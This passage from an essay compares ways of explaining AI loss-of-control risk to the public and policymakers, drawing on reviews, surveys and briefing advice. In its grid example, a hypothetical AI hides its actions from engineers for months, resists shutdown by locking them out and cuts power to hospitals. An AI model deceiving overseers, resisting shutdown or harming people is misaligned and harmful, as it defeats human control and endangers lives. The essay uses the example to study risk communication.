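The critics focus mostly on institutions. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". Many of the papers treated AI as a rival to humans or assumed it would become conscious, and few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. The three researchers think such speculation harms efforts to regulate the damage AI already does. They ask whether existential risks are what another scholar calls "wishful worries", problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones.

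One of their examples is California's failed Senate Bill 1047, which referred to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Critics say such bills steer debate towards speculative threats, when legislators could be dealing with monopolies, society's dependence on privately owned infrastructure, or the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. A *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* made a similar complaint: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

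*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which distract from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk increased investment, someone would still have to show that the investment distracted people from present harms.

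Bareis and colleagues show that the language of extinction has reached politicians. The president of the European Commission, for example, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a 2023 speech. But this does not show that politicians would otherwise have done more about monopolies. The review's findings about the papers are more convincing, although search terms such as "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI" would tend to pick out the more dramatic ones.

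Critics and supporters of a systems framing largely agree about what to examine. Bareis and colleagues want people to examine how society uses AI and who has power over it, and an analyst examines the same things when she draws a control structure. The two sides disagree about whether some future AI could escape that structure.

### What changes people's minds

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to hear Soares speak at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spent about 13 minutes summarising the case that advanced AI could cause extinction and another 35 discussing it with Kestin, who raised counterarguments. He then took questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed the survey before and after the event. They estimated the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could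 develop AI largely unimpeded.

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, and this was a move of only one range. The average rose by only about six percentage points, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject moved most, by 12 points on average, and their confidence also rose most. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised theirs.

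The study had no comparison group, its audience had chosen to attend, and the speaker helped write it. It suggests that an hour's discussion can persuade newcomers who are already interested. It did not test whether they could explain afterwards how the danger would arise, so their new confidence may not reflect better understanding.

Trippenbach and colleagues studied which messages about AI would move people who had not sought out the subject. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. The 18 messages covered six themes. Those about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

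The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about something unlike their own lives. Their test cannot confirm these explanations, because it only ranked the messages against one another and did not measure whether any changed an opinion. The group also wants to mobilise the public, so it was looking for effective slogans. Its claim that the theme matters more than the wording is also doubtful, because one badly received message, about AI as a therapist, was largely responsible for the mental health theme's low score.

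Vivid stories can help people think of a wider range of harms. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types and measured how evenly the answers were spread. Shannon entropy, the measure it used, was 2.3 for people who had no story (roughly equivalent to an even spread over 5 types), 2.9 for those who read one (8 types) and 3.7 for those who also discussed it (13 types). Discussion seems to have helped at least as much as the story did. A story about AI takeover may therefore be a reasonable way to introduce the subject, provided that people then discuss it.

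### Advice from people who brief policymakers

People who write for policymakers have views on what works, but nobody has tested those views. Ritika Verma, who co-wrote IST's warning framework, says it is not a policymaker's job to know the technical details, but policymakers do need to ask the right questions. Her team chose "indications and warning" partly because policymakers already know it from national security. Her co-author Mariami Tkeshelashvili wants to observe what is happening instead of "dancing around hypotheticals".

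Verma also reduces the difference between the framework's third and fourth warning levels to whether people can still reverse what is happening. A busy legislator is more likely to remember this than the framework's list of conditions. The team does not always follow its own advice. Steven Kelly, the third author, says that loss of control threatens "the foundational assumption that humans direct their own destiny", which is at least as abstract as the language the framework is meant to replace.

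*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a Federation of American Scientists briefing booklet for American policymakers, warns that people interpret the same facts differently depending on what they already think AI is. For example, if they are told that AI speeds up cyberattacks, someone who considers AI mostly hype will think the danger is overrated, someone who considers it a normal technology will expect defences to catch up over a couple of decades, and someone who expects superintelligence may want radical changes to regulation.

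The booklet therefore suggests questions for lawmakers to put to anyone who proposes a policy:

- Who or what is the relevant actor: people, people working with AI, or an AI system by itself?
- What evidence are you relying on?
- Are you mainly worried about accidents, deliberate misuse or losing control of autonomous systems?
- What evidence would change your mind?
- Will that evidence arrive before it is too late to act?

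The first and third questions would have separated the dangers that the Korea Times grouped together. But neither the booklet nor the IST interview describes a meeting in which the advice helped a lawmaker understand the risk better, so it is hard to know whether it works.

### One risk in three versions

Suppose that an AI agent manages a region's electricity grid, and the people responsible for it may become unable to take over. Here is the risk as a takeover story:

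> The system that runs the region's electricity has begun to protect itself. For months it has hidden what it is doing from the engineers. When they try to switch it off, it locks them out and cuts power to the city, including the hospitals. Other systems join it, and nobody knows how to regain control of the grid.

As a formal definition:

Loss of control over a grid-management system means that no one, including its operator, controls the system, and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. This can happen because the system resists intervention or because the operator has come to depend on it, and it can happen without any harm having occurred.

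And as a chain of people:

Suppose an AI agent switches power lines for a region. The night engineer must see what it is doing, but its logs leave out some of its actions. Her manager must understand the warnings, but he has had no training. The director must decide whether to stop the agent, and fears that doing so would cause a blackout. If the agent is stopped, staff must run the grid by hand, which none of them has practised.

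| Version | What a listener learns | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover story | Why the outcome would be terrible, and who would suffer | Who gave the system this power, and how likely the events are |
| Formal definition | Which situations count, including ones where no harm has happened yet | What the situation would look like, and what anyone could do about it |
| Chain of people | Where oversight is weak, and what to repair | How bad the outcome could be, and whether the agent is hiding its actions or the logs are merely faulty |

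The story is probably the easiest to remember. But a listener would conclude that the solution is to build a machine that does not want to protect itself, or no machine at all, and would have no reason to ask whether the engineers had practised running the grid. The definition would help a lawyer decide whether a company has to report an incident, but few people would repeat it to a friend.

The chain gives a listener questions to ask about her own electricity company, but it also makes the problem look more manageable than it may be. She might conclude that better logs, some training and an annual drill would make the grid safe. These would help with a faulty agent, but a very capable one trying to deceive the engineer might get past all of them. Someone using the chain should therefore add a sentence about what happens if the agent is working against the people in it.

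### Whether a systems explanation communicates better

The claim that the systems framing is easier to communicate rests on the experience of people who favor it. No published experiment seems to have tested whether lay people understand loss of control better from a systems explanation than from a takeover story or a definition. None of Trippenbach and colleagues' six themes was about oversight, and Hoes and Gilardi compared kinds of harm, not kinds of explanation.

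Research on other subjects offers some support. In experiments described in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar showed people television news about problems such as poverty. Those who saw a report about one poor person tended to hold individuals responsible, while those who saw a report on general conditions were more likely to hold society responsible. Michael Ranney and Dav Clark found in 2016 that a text of about 400 words on how the greenhouse effect works increased people's understanding of global warming and their acceptance that it is happening. Explaining a mechanism can therefore help people understand and accept a problem, but the greenhouse effect is settled physics, whereas experts still disagree about how people might lose control of AI.

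An obvious drawback of the systems framing is its jargon. The Federation of American Scientists' booklet tells policymakers that they should often analyse "the human–machine ecosystem", and it calls deployment a "sociotechnical problem". It puts the same idea much better when it says that a human in the loop "is only meaningful if that human can actually exercise judgment". Most terms from safety engineering also have a plain equivalent. For example, "inadequate feedback to the controller" usually means that somebody did not know what was going on.

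Systems explanations can also be dull, but Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* offers a vivid one. It compares using AI agents for long tasks to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog in the hope that it will tidy the garden. If the dog jumped the fence and damaged cars, people would say that strapping the weedwhacker to it was a stupid idea, not that the dog had gone rogue. The analogy needs no jargon and directs attention to the person who made the decision. However, it makes agents look more random than they are, since a dog would not have joined 700 others in a planned attack.

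Newport's dog has one owner, but an AI agent may have a developer, a company that deploys it, a business customer and a user. Each of them can blame another, which the AI researcher Kate Crawford, whom Ahmed quotes, calls "accountability laundering". A systems explanation could make this worse, because if every accident has many causes, a chief executive can agree that the system failed and face no consequences herself.

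A systems explanation can still hold people accountable if it says what each person had to do. "Oversight was insufficient" doesn't identify who was responsible. "The director received the warning on Monday and had the authority to stop the agent, but let it run until Thursday" makes clear who has to answer for the delay. It doesn't make the director the only person at fault, because readers can still ask why the board had told her to avoid a blackout at any cost.

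Testing the three versions directly would not be difficult. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one and ask them a week later what could go wrong, who could prevent it and how serious it would be. If answers on a five-point scale typically varied by about one point, around 250 people per version would usually be enough to detect a difference of a quarter of a point, about the size of the effect that Hoes and Gilardi found. They should also ask readers to classify a minor incident, such as the gym booking, because people would not have learned much about loss of control from an explanation that frightened them about everything.
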